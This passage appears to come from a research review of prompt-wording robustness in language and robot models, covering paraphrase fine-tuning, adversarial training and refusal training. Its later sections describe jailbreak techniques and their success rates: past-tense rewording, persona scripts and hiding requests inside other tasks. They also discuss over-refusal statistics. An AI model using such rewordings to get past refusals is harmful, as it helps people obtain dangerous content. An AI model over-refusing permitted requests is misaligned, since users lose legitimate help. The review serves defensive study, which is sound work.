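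All five models in the main comparison scored 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new instructions. The paper's summary gives an average drop of more than five points, but the detailed results average 3.8. Instruction sensitivity also rose, from 2.1 to 5.2 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. Larger versions of Flan-T5 were affected at least as much as smaller ones.

The drop was larger for less familiar instructions. On MMLU, where the students' instructions produced hidden states close to those of the training instructions, no model lost more than 2.2 points. On one group of classification tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca fell from 32.1% to 16.4%.

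Sun and colleagues also gave the largest Flan-T5 instructions for the wrong task. In one case, the model had to identify the language of a text, but the instruction, taken from its training data, asked which category four words belong to. On average over seven datasets, these wrong but familiar instructions worked better than correct unfamiliar ones. This may be because the model could infer the task from the text and the answer options, and the familiar instruction mainly prompted it to answer in the right format.

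These models had at most 13 billion parameters and are now more than three years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because it directly compares wordings that were in training with wordings that were not.

### Refusals of harmful requests

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models to refuse harmful requests carries over to other natural prompts. For each of 100 harmful requests in a public benchmark, they generated about 1,000 plain paraphrases and about 1,000 other prompts related in meaning, without asking for prompts that would get past refusals.

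GPT-4o gave no harmful answer to any of the 100 original requests. At least one paraphrase produced a harmful answer for 67 of them, and at least one related prompt did so for 89. These figures are high partly because each request had 1,000 chances to succeed. Only about 2% of the paraphrases and 4% of the related prompts worked. Refusal training therefore carried over to the great majority of new prompts, but it gives little protection against someone who can keep trying.

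The successes were also unevenly spread, since every paraphrase failed for a third of the requests. In a separate analysis of GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded less often when the prompts were more similar to the original request. This fits what Sun and colleagues found for ordinary instructions. But even a small change can matter, and a later section describes what happens when harmful requests are put in the past tense.

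The related prompts differ more from the original requests than plain paraphrases do, since they can add details. Newer models have since replaced all the models in this study, so its success rates may not apply to current models.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that these models often don't cope equally well with varied wording, though developers hope they will because they are built on models that already handle text and images. In simulation, a model called π0.5 succeeded in all 50 attempts with the instruction "switch on the stove", but in only one of 50 with "switch on the hot plate".

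Their results for another model, π0, are more relevant to training on rephrased prompts, because an earlier team had already fine-tuned it on rephrased instructions. Watts and Cui estimate that this fine-tuning raised success on naturally worded requests by 20% in relative terms. But small changes in wording still had large effects. The model succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" but only 8% without the word "purple". In another task, adding "purple" lowered success by 30 percentage points.

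Watts and Cui searched for large differences, so these examples are extremes. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons. Chance could plausibly explain some of the smaller differences they report, but not a fall from 50 successes to one.

A model can also look robust because the instruction has little effect on what it does. Deliberately convoluted wording cut π0.5's success rate from 97% to 47% on tasks from its fine-tuning data. On other tasks, the success rate was 52% with the standard instructions and 48% with the convoluted ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Watts and Cui suggest that the model responds to language only where it has been trained to. They cite earlier work in which robot models did as well with nonsensical instructions as with sensible ones, because they carried out the same memorised movements either way.

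Wording may also explain some of a model's failures on new tasks. π0's success was 21 points lower on tasks whose instructions contained nouns absent from its training data, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Watts and Cui searched for the best wording of each task. This comparison covers only 12 tasks.

### Rewriting the instruction at the time of use

Watts and Cui's remedy leaves the robot model unchanged and rewrites the instruction before the model receives it. They first scored thousands of wordings, using simulated attempts at eight practice tasks and an indirect measure of performance on 208 others. Claude then turned the results into 10–20 written rules, such as keeping "plate" and never replacing it with "dish". A language model applies the rules once to each new instruction, before the robot moves.

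On 12 tasks kept out of this process, the best type of rulebook raised π0's success rate by a relative 16–27%. The absolute gains were modest. With Claude as the rewriter, success on 363 human-written instructions rose from 23% to about 28%. The full set of rules improved success on these instructions by a relative 11% over a rewriter with only one generic rule, so part of the gain came from rewriting itself.

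The same method raised π0.5's success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from its fine-tuning data, but did not help on other tasks. Rewriting may also make a good instruction worse. Rewriting with only the generic rule lowered π0's success on the benchmark's standard instructions from 36.1% to 30.5%, although there were only 12 such instructions.

Fine-tuning on rephrased prompts is meant to help a model handle more wordings, whereas rewriting prompts before they reach the model is meant to reduce the variety it receives. Rewriting is useful when a developer can't retrain the model, but it adds a delay of roughly 4–20 seconds and depends on the rewriter keeping the meaning. Using a related approach, Faghih and colleagues found that models also recovered some of their lost accuracy on factual and mathematical questions by paraphrasing each question themselves.

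Another option is to change the robot model's weights directly. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026), a robot model that succeeded in 86% of practice attempts often carried out a different familiar task when synonyms replaced the usual names. Three independent editing sessions each improved its success on 765 held-out paraphrases.

### Several explanations for the same gap

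A model's score can fall after rewording for several reasons. The model may have memorised the original questions during training, for example. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* raises this possibility because scores tended to fall more on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. The evidence is weak, since the trend covers only six benchmarks and is not statistically significant. If memorisation is the cause, the original score was too high and the score on paraphrases is the better estimate of the model's ability.

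Addepalli and colleagues face a similar problem with refusals. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 29 of the 100 original requests, while GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 gave none. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have been trained on these requests, but the models may also be better at recognising harm.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning covered too few wordings, the problem that rephrased training prompts are meant to fix. Sun and colleagues could test this because they knew the training instructions. They explain in a later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, that they left out Llama 2 Chat because its fine-tuning data were not available.

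Outsiders can check some other explanations for the gap between a model's scores on original and reworded prompts without seeing the training data. They can measure how often the model's answers change when the same prompt is repeated word for word. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out this source of noise in models that grade other models' answers. The new wording may also simply be harder, which is more likely if people or many unrelated models struggle with it too. But to find out whether varied training prompts would close the gap, researchers need to train models that differ only in the wordings they learn from.

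## Fine-tuning experiments with varied instructions on ordinary tasks

Developers who adapt a model to one task often train it with a single instruction, so that is the natural baseline for judging varied instructions. Choi found that such training made small models less dependent on exact wording.

The task was to label a passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" according to whether it answers a search query. Choi trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, always with the same instruction, then tested them with ten other instructions that asked for the same judgement. This tests new wordings, the smallest shift. For each query, the model ranked 100 passages by how much more probable it made "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. The table gives instruction sensitivity across the ten instructions.

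| Parameters | Before training | After training with a short instruction | After training with a long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4 billion | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8 billion | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

At the two smaller sizes, sensitivity fell by 54–71%. In the smallest model, this was mostly because the worst instructions improved the most. When the prompt asked "Does the passage answer the query?", that model scored 0.20 before training and 0.48 after training with the short instruction. With the instruction that had originally worked best, its score rose only from 0.48 to 0.54.

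The largest model was already fairly stable, and neither training instruction changed its stability by a statistically distinguishable amount. The difference between the two trained versions is statistically reliable, though, and had the same sign in all three repeated runs. The short training instruction asks whether the passage answers the query, while the long one adds strict criteria, such as rejecting passages that only touch on the topic. Training with the long one raised the model's average score but slightly lowered its score on the plain question above, from 0.70 to 0.69. The short instruction may have worked better because it was closer to the test instructions, though Choi did not isolate the cause. Gemma-2-9B showed the same tendency less clearly and Mistral-7B did not show it at all, so size alone can't explain it.

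In Choi's second task, matching products to shopping queries, sensitivity rose under only one of two scoring methods. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote out its label, sensitivity rose from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity fell from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed at 0.014. The model wrote a valid label more than 99.8% of the time, so badly formatted answers can't explain the difference.

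These experiments show that fine-tuning a small model on a task can make it less sensitive to wording, even when the wording stays the same throughout training. Choi didn't train any model on several instructions, so the experiments don't show what varied wordings would add.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues also found that training on a single template carried over to new wordings. They fine-tuned 12 models to draw random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. Without training, language models do this badly and tend to return the same few numbers. Every training prompt used the same sentence, with different distributions and parameters filled in. On 12 families of distributions absent from training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. They then reworded the sentence in four ways,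 and the fine-tuned models did better with their worst rewording than the original models did with their best.

A model could do well on that comparison and still be considerably sensitive to wording, since one that had cut its error to a quarter could lose half of that gain under a new wording and still be ahead. But the training did have effects well outside its own format. On requests that mention no distribution, such as naming a random city, 8 of the 12 models gave more varied answers than before. However, scores on school maths problems fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on bare numbers encouraged shorter answers with less reasoning. They did not train on adversarial rewordings, so their results can't show whether these would have helped more.

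### When a model ignores its instructions

In Choi's experiments, the new instructions ask for the same output as the training instruction. A model can therefore do well by ignoring the instruction and labelling every passage as it did in training. Its instruction sensitivity would then be zero. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, studied tasks in which ignoring the instruction leads to a wrong answer.

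One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 3,981 examples from a small grid with one box. Each example showed the current grid and the correct next move (up, down, left or right). The test prompts gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down, or A for up and B for down. The puzzles were no harder, but the models had to answer with the names in the prompt.

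The other task was a card game in which the player combines four cards with arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings were all worth 10 in training, but the test prompts changed the rule so that they were all worth 5 or all worth 7.

These prompts change the instructions rather than rephrase them, because the right output changes with the prompt. In Sokoban, Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles with the usual names and none with any of the new ones, and Llama fell from 92% to none. In the card game, Llama fell from 71% to none and Qwen from 61% to about 24%.

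Early in training, the models usually answered with the names that the prompt asked for, and their success with new names generally rose for a short time. It then collapsed, while their success with the usual names stayed high.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues built "fake environments", which gave one instruction and scored the answer by another. The prompt told the model to answer with numbers, but the puzzle program accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". A model could therefore succeed only by ignoring the prompt and using the vocabulary from its training. Qwen succeeded 93% of the time and Llama 90%, which showed that both could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the list of names in the prompt.

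The training loss explains how this can happen. Write $s$ for the current grid, $a(s)$ for the right move and $c$ for the list of names in the prompt. The right answer is

$$y=c(a(s)),$$

the name that the list gives to the right move. If every training example has the same list $c_0$, the model can reach the lowest possible loss by learning $c_0(a(s))$ as a function of the grid alone. The training data never penalises it for ignoring the list. This is also a likely reason why the single template of Baldelli and colleagues did less harm: the distribution and its parameters changed from prompt to prompt, so their models had to use them.

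The explanation doesn't account for every failure. As it predicts, Llama scored 68% in the card game when the prompt gave new card values but the scoring used the old ones. Qwen scored only 1% on that test, so most of its errors with new card values must have had another cause.

Lin and colleagues addressed this by varying the part of the prompt that had been fixed. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words and explained in the prompt which word meant which move. Because the words changed each time, a model could not predict the answer from the grid alone. For the cards, they trained with several sets of values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9 for jacks, queens and kings. The table gives Qwen's success rates in Sokoban, including runs with worked reasoning and reinforcement learning.

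| Training | Usual names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Large grid, two boxes | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Answers only, varied names | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 9% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 28% | 3% |
| Worked reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 10% | 0% |

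Fine-tuning on varied names raised success on the new names from 0% to 84–92%, and Llama's results were almost the same. The effect is far too large to be a scoring artefact. Success in the fake environment also fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the models had begun to use the list. In the card game, success with new values rose to 64–72%.

The shift is still fairly small. Training used random words and the tests used letters, digits and symbols, but the rest of the prompt was the same. Training also included jacks worth 7, so making all the face cards worth 7 was only partly new. Lin and colleagues drew the names at random rather than searching for ones that were difficult for the models, so the result is evidence for variety and not for adversarial selection.

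It also suggests a risk in training only on rephrasings. When every wording of a request has the same answer, a model can lower its loss by relying less on the wording. In Lin and colleagues' data, a change in the prompt changes the answer, so the model has to rely on the wording more. A model trained only on rephrasings could score well on consistency but miss a change in wording that should change its answer, much like the robot models that made the same movements when given nonsensical instructions. Including some near-identical prompts with different right answers would guard against this, though no study in this section tests that combination directly.

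### Harder tasks and worked reasoning

Varied instructions did not reliably help the models solve harder problems, which differ more from the training data than problems with renamed moves do. On a larger grid with two boxes, Qwen's success rate fell from 19% to 9% when it was trained with varied instructions, while Llama's rose from 8% to 12%. In the card game, neither model scored above 4%, with or without varied instructions, when some cards had values from 14 to 19, which never appeared in training.

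Training on examples that showed the reasoning as well as the answer helped much more. To make these examples, Lin and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with reinforcement learning. They then had it write 16 solutions to each training problem and kept the correct ones. After training on these, both models scored 80% on the card problems with larger numbers. On problems with five cards instead of four, Qwen's score rose from 0% to 26% and Llama's from 1% to 18%.

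Reasoning examples did not replace varied instructions, however, since Qwen trained on worked reasoning with fixed names still solved only 22% of the puzzles with mixed symbols. Combining worked reasoning with varied instructions raised this to 100% and gave the best result on the hardest puzzles. In these experiments, varied instructions taught the models to use the information in the prompt, and reasoning examples taught them a method that carried over to harder problems.

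### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Lin and colleagues were responding to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same card game and on navigating city streets. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised to new rules and new visual inputs. Those trained with supervised fine-tuning did well on the training rules but failed when the rules changed. The models still needed some supervised fine-tuning first, to make the format of their answers stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

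Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure but concluded that it came mainly from the fixed instructions in the data. With varied instructions and worked reasoning, their supervised models matched or beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test. The exception was the card game with five cards, where Llama scored 37% with reinforcement learning and 23% without it.

This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always lead to memorisation. It is weaker evidence that supervised fine-tuning is as good as reinforcement learning, because the supervised models learned from varied instructions and no run combined varied instructions with reinforcement learning. When both methods used reasoning and fixed instructions, neither was consistently better. For Qwen in Sokoban, reinforcement learning scored higher with mixed symbols (55% against 22%), and supervised fine-tuning scored higher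 with numbers (80% against 69%).

The reasoning examples also came from a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so a developer who followed this recipe would still need reinforcement learning, or some other source of correct reasoning, to make the training data. The Sokoban reward gave full marks only for the expert's own move, so it could give a lower score to an equally good alternative. Llama trained with this reward reached only 43% on the ordinary puzzles, which suggests that reinforcement learning had not worked well there even before the instructions changed.

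Lin and colleagues also saved several versions of each model during training and reported results for the one with the best average test score. The tests are therefore not fully held-out, and the scores are probably somewhat too high. This bias matters less for a rise from 0% to 90% than for differences of a few points. The study covers two tasks and two fairly small models.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes part of the difference to data. Filtering the supervised fine-tuning examples narrowed the gap in its experiments on models that handle both text and images. Lin and colleagues instead tried two penalties that limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. Both improved on ordinary answer-only training, but helped less than varied prompts with new instructions and sometimes lowered performance on the original task.

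### Training on many ordinary wordings

Prompt-agnostic fine-tuning (PAFT), the method of Wei and colleagues, changes only how the prompt asks for the same answer, whereas the Sokoban and card experiments changed what the prompt said. PAFT trains on prompts picked at random from a machine-written pool. Its questions and answers come from the same dataset as in ordinary fine-tuning, so it deliberately adds only the varied wording.

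Wei and colleagues trained models on about 400 prompts and set aside 50 for testing. On the unseen prompts, these models had higher average accuracy than models trained on one fixed prompt, and their accuracy varied less. About ten training prompts were often enough for most of the benefit, but the same writers produced the training and test prompts, so ten may be enough only for other prompts of the same kind.

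Wei and colleagues argue that fixed prompts undermine robustness, while Choi found that training on a fixed prompt made small models more robust. Choi compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, whereas Wei and colleagues' case for PAFT rests mainly on comparing training on fixed prompts with training on varied ones. Both claims can be true, because fixed-prompt training can make a model more robust than it was before but less robust than training on many prompts would. The tasks and models also differed, and Choi's 8-billion-parameter results show that even the choice of training instruction can affect the outcome.

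PAFT samples prompts at random and doesn't favour prompts on which the model does poorly. Wei and colleagues leave adversarial selection to future work, so their results don't show whether it would help.

Random sampling affects the model's internal states only indirectly, through the loss on its answers. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) acts on those states directly. It pairs each training example with a second one that has the same input and answer but a differently worded instruction. Alongside the ordinary loss on the answer, it adds a loss that pulls the two hidden states together. In its usual form, a contrastive loss is

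$$-\log\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)}}{e^{\beta\,\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)}+\sum_j e^{\beta\,\mathrm{sim}(h,h_j^-)}},$$

where $h$ and $h^+$ are the hidden states of the equivalent pair, the $h_j^-$ are the hidden states of examples that should stay distinct, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when the equivalent pair is much more similar than the other pairs. Without the other examples, the model could lower the loss by giving every prompt nearly the same hidden state.

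Liu and Chu say that bringing the hidden states closer together lowers the upper bound on the difference between the outputs, as long as the output doesn't also become more sensitive to the hidden state. According to Choi's review of earlier work, the method improves generalisation to unseen formulations, which are at least new wordings. But the method contrasts equivalent examples with non-equivalent ones, not hard wordings with easy ones, so it doesn't test adversarial selection.

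Sun and colleagues use a related method that also compares outputs. They train a few extra vectors placed before the prompt and penalise differences between the output probabilities for the original instruction and those for a GPT-4 paraphrase of it.

### Training on difficult wordings

Randomly chosen wordings may include few that the model gets wrong, and searching text for the wordings it handles worst takes a lot of compute. Fu and Barez instead train the model with a vector $\delta$ added to its hidden state, a method they call latent adversarial paraphrasing.

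To make $\delta$ large while keeping the loss on the right answer within a margin $\epsilon$ of its original value, the method minimises

$$-\lVert\delta\rVert+\lambda\left(|J_\delta-J_0|-\epsilon\right).$$

Here $J_0$ is the original loss and $J_\delta$ is the loss with $\delta$ added. The method alternates between two steps. One changes $\delta$ to lower this quantity, which makes $\delta$ larger unless the penalty outweighs the gain. The other raises the weight $\lambda$ when the loss has increased by more than $\epsilon$ and lowers it otherwise. The method also needs ordinary fine-tuning examples. In one set of runs, the worst-case score fell from 4.98% to 0.30% without them, and to 1.56% without the penalty on changes in the loss.

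Fu and Barez tested the method on RobustAlpacaEval. The table gives the win rate against GPT-4 on the worst wording of each request. Two of the methods in the table used 10,000 ordinary paraphrases. One added them to the training data, and the other trained the model to give similar outputs to a request and its paraphrase.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
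| Added paraphrases | 1.77% | 1.64% | 2.50% |
| Similar outputs across paraphrases | 3.09% | 1.00% | 1.36% |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 1.99% | 1.59% | 4.01% |

Latent adversarial paraphrasing scored between 0.5 and 4 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison with added paraphrases is a better test of whether adversarial training helps, and there the differences were +0.2, −0.05 and +1.5 points. The tests used 100 requests for the first two models and 40 for the third, so winning one more request in every wording would add 1 point or 2.5 points respectively. Each difference is therefore worth less than one request. The scores also seem noisy, since the full method scored 4.98% on Llama 3 8B in a separate experiment on removing parts of the method, compared with 1.99% in the main comparison.

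The average win rates are slightly more favourable to latent adversarial paraphrasing, which beat added paraphrases by 0.7 to 1.7 points on all three models. Fu and Barez also trained Llama 3 8B further on pairs of better and worse answers, after either ordinary fine-tuning or their own method. Starting from their method instead of ordinary fine-tuning raised the final average from 24.6% to 31.5%, but the worst-case score only from 4.8% to 5.1%. The method may well improve answers overall, but this is weak evidence that it specifically protects against the worst wordings.

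The test prompts were ordinary paraphrases of requests that weren't in the training data, so the shift in wording was small. This is the only method in this section whose developers directly compared adversarial training with training on ordinary paraphrases. They found no clear advantage for adversarial training on the measure the method was meant to improve.

*RoParQ* (Minjoon Choi, 2025) selected questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered inconsistently when they were reworded. Two language models each paraphrased about 31,600 multiple-choice questions, giving three wordings of each question, including the original. Llama answered each wording eight times, with the answer options in a different order each time. A question was kept if Llama got only one or two of its three wordings right in all eight orders. This left 10,274 questions, of which 70% were for training.

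The training examples teach a routine as well as an answer. The prompt tells the model to restate the question in its own words, write a paraphrase and check that the same option is still correct. To measure consistency, Minjoon Choi takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averages it over the questions and converts it to a logarithmic score:

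$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\right).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation for question $i$, and a higher score means greater consistency. On general-knowledge questions, Llama's score rose from 2.19 to 2.63, which corresponds to a fall in average standard deviation from 22 to 16 percentage points. For Mistral-7B, the average standard deviation fell from 16 to 14 points, and for Qwen3-4B from 14 to 13. Accuracy also rose by about 2 to 4 points.

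On maths questions, Qwen improved slightly in both accuracy and consistency. Llama became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from training, because the fine-tuned models also used the special prompt during testing, while the original models used an ordinary one. The instruction to paraphrase and check may have helped without any fine-tuning, as it does for some models when they reword questions themselves. Running the original models with the special prompt would have separated the two effects.

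Llama's improvement may also be overstated, because Minjoon Choi chose both the training and the test questions for Llama's inconsistency on them, which made its starting score unusually low. Almost any change to the model or prompt would probably make it look more consistent on those questions, even if it were no more consistent in general. Llama did start with the lowest consistency of the ten models tested, below the less accurate Mistral-7B, and it improved the most on general knowledge. The results for Mistral and Qwen don't have this problem, and their gains on general knowledge were smaller.

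The test questions were new, but the same two models had paraphrased them under the same instructions, so the tests mostly involved new wordings. The study also lacked a comparison with training on randomly chosen questions.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether paraphrases from their adversarial writer, the small model described earlier, are useful for training. They used it to reword factual questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset, discarded paraphrases that failed the check on meaning, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give the original answers. They kept paraphrases whether or not Qwen3-8B could already answer them correctly. The writer had learned by causing errors in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, so some of its paraphrases may have been easy for Qwen3-8B.

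Four writers each produced up to eight paraphrases of each test question, and only one of them had written the training data. The tests also included PopQA, a different set of factual questions. The table gives the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in every wording that passed the check.

| Writer of the test paraphrases | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
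|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained adversarial writer | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% | 18.7% | 7.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% | 19.1% | 9.2% | 12.9% |

The gains were about as large on rewordings by other writers as on those by the writer used for training, so the model had not just learned one writer's style. This test is stronger than most of those above, and the other writers' rewordings probably count as a modestly new kind. PopQA adds questions from another dataset, but the task is still to answer short factual questions, and the gains were smaller.

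Qwen3-8B answered more consistently across wordings, but the results didn't show that it knew more. With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, the share of questions that it got right in some wordings but not others fell by half, from 36% to 18%. The share that it got right in at least one wording also fell, from 42% to 36%. This second drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost knowledge, because a model that gives different guesses to eight paraphrases has more chances to be right once than a model that repeats the same answer.

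Average accuracy on the individual paraphrases also rose, by 3 to 5 points on SimpleQuestions and 1 to 3 points on PopQA. The model may have benefited from practice at recalling short facts in the expected format, which ordinary questions would also have provided. Yu and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. It had no control model trained on ordinary paraphrases or on the original questions, so it can't show whether adversarial paraphrases work better than ordinary ones.

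## Fine-tuning refusals on reworded harmful requests

Rewording is harder to handle for refusals than for arithmetic, where the answer stays the same however the problem is worded. A disguised harmful request and a harmless question in the same style may differ by only a few words but need opposite responses. A developer has to train the model to refuse harmful requests in disguises it hasn't seen, while still answering the harmless questions.

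A crude but useful picture treats refusal as a threshold. Suppose that every prompt gets a score for how harmful it looks, and the model refuses any prompt whose score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces attack success but raises over-refusal. To improve both, training has to move the scores of harmful and harmless prompts further apart. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

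$$d=\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{attack success rate})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{over-refusal rate}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. A model with 20% attack success and 20% over-refusal has a $d$ of about 1.7. If a developer only lowers its threshold until attack success reaches 5%, over-refusal rises to about 48% and $d$ stays the same. The formula is approximate, partly because a model can give a harmless answer to a harmful request without refusing it.

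Developers face this trade-off in released models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refuses more. Filters outside the model have the same problem. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. However, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests, with among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

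### The past-tense study

In 2024, changing the tense of a harmful request was enough to get past many leading models' refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did the same thing in the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one answer harmful. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives attack success for five of their eight models.

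| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the gap, since a single past-tense attempt on GPT-4o succeeded for 57% of requests. The measured rate also depended on the judge. GPT-4o's rate was 65% when judged by Llama 3 70B, which was instructed to call an answer unsafe only if it gave specific details. This lower rate may be closer to the real danger, because some answers to a question about the past are history rather than usable instructions.

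Resistance to an older attack, which adds machine-optimised strings of characters to a request, didn't carry over to past-tense questions. R2D2's developers had trained it to resist such strings, yet it did worst of the eight models on past-tense questions, though it was also the weakest on direct requests. GPT-4o almost completely resisted a set of strings that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo for 47% of requests, but it was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to past-tense questions.

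Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the refusal training contained too few past-tense examples. They also suggest that models represent past and present tense differently, whereas the same request in two languages produces similar hidden states. That similarity would explain why refusals trained in English often carry over to other languages. They didn't measure the hidden states, so this part is a hypothesis.

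They tested fine-tuning as a remedy. Using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the harmful requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation to limit over-refusal, which they measured on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

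| Share of refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Attack success within 20 attempts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

Cutting attack success by the first 50 points raised over-refusal by 3 points, and removing the last 24 raised it by another 16. The model with 2% refusals still did better on both measures than Llama 3 8B, which had 27% attack success and 19% over-refusal.

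The same model, following the same instructions, put both the training requests and the new test requests into the past tense. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can close a known gap with a few hundred examples, but not whether the training also protects against the future tense or other rewordings. The over-refusal test may also understate how much the training increases refusals of harmless requests, because its borderline requests weren't chosen to resemble innocent questions about the past, the harmless prompts most similar to the training data. A model could refuse every historical question on a sensitive topic and still do well on this test.

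### What later models do

Reasoning before answering did not remove the weakness at first. OpenAI trained o1-mini and o1-preview to reason about usage policies, but past-tense requests still had success rates of 84% and 78% against them. Many of the models' answers did give less usable detail. OpenAI's separate filter on incoming prompts had a similar gap, blocking 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

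In later tests, some models handled familiar disguises well and unfamiliar ones badly. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried well-known scripts that tell a model to play an unrestricted character. Within five attempts, these scripts worked for at most 1% of requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, while the same requests in plain words worked for 7% and 5% respectively. Luo and Han attribute this to safety training against fixed personas. The scripts themselves seem to make the models more likely to refuse, which helps against attackers but could also lead a model to refuse harmless role play.

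Hiding the request inside a different task was far more effective. Within 36 attempts, the best such disguise succeeded for 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8% and 6% for plain requests given as many attempts. Luo and Han turned reasoning off for all models, so they might refuse more of these requests in normal use.

Rewording harmful requests in the past tense still works on some image generators. In *PAST2HARM* (2026), it raised the success rate on one of them from 31% to 88% within eight attempts. Newer chat models are more resistant to rewording. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the most effective automated rewording method succeeded in 5–9% of attempts on three recent Claude models.

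### WildJailbreak, a public source of disguised requests

Developers who collect a few hundred examples of each disguise after it is discovered will always lag behind attackers. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tried to cover many disguises at once. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere searched real chatbot conversations for prompts that had led a lightly safety-trained model to give harmful answers. GPT-4 then identified about 105,000 tactics in these prompts, and the researchers grouped the tactics into 5,688 clusters.

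They used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with answers. It contains about 50,000 plain harmful requests, 50,000 plain harmless ones that use similar words, 83,000 disguised harmful requests and 79,000 harmless prompts that look like them. A language model made each disguised harmful request by rewriting a plain one with two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Filters removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or lost the harmful intent. Each remaining rewrite kept the refusal written for the plain request.

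The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of this dataset. The table's first three result columns show attack success, and the last shows refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The "other disguises" are human-written scripts collected in an earlier project.

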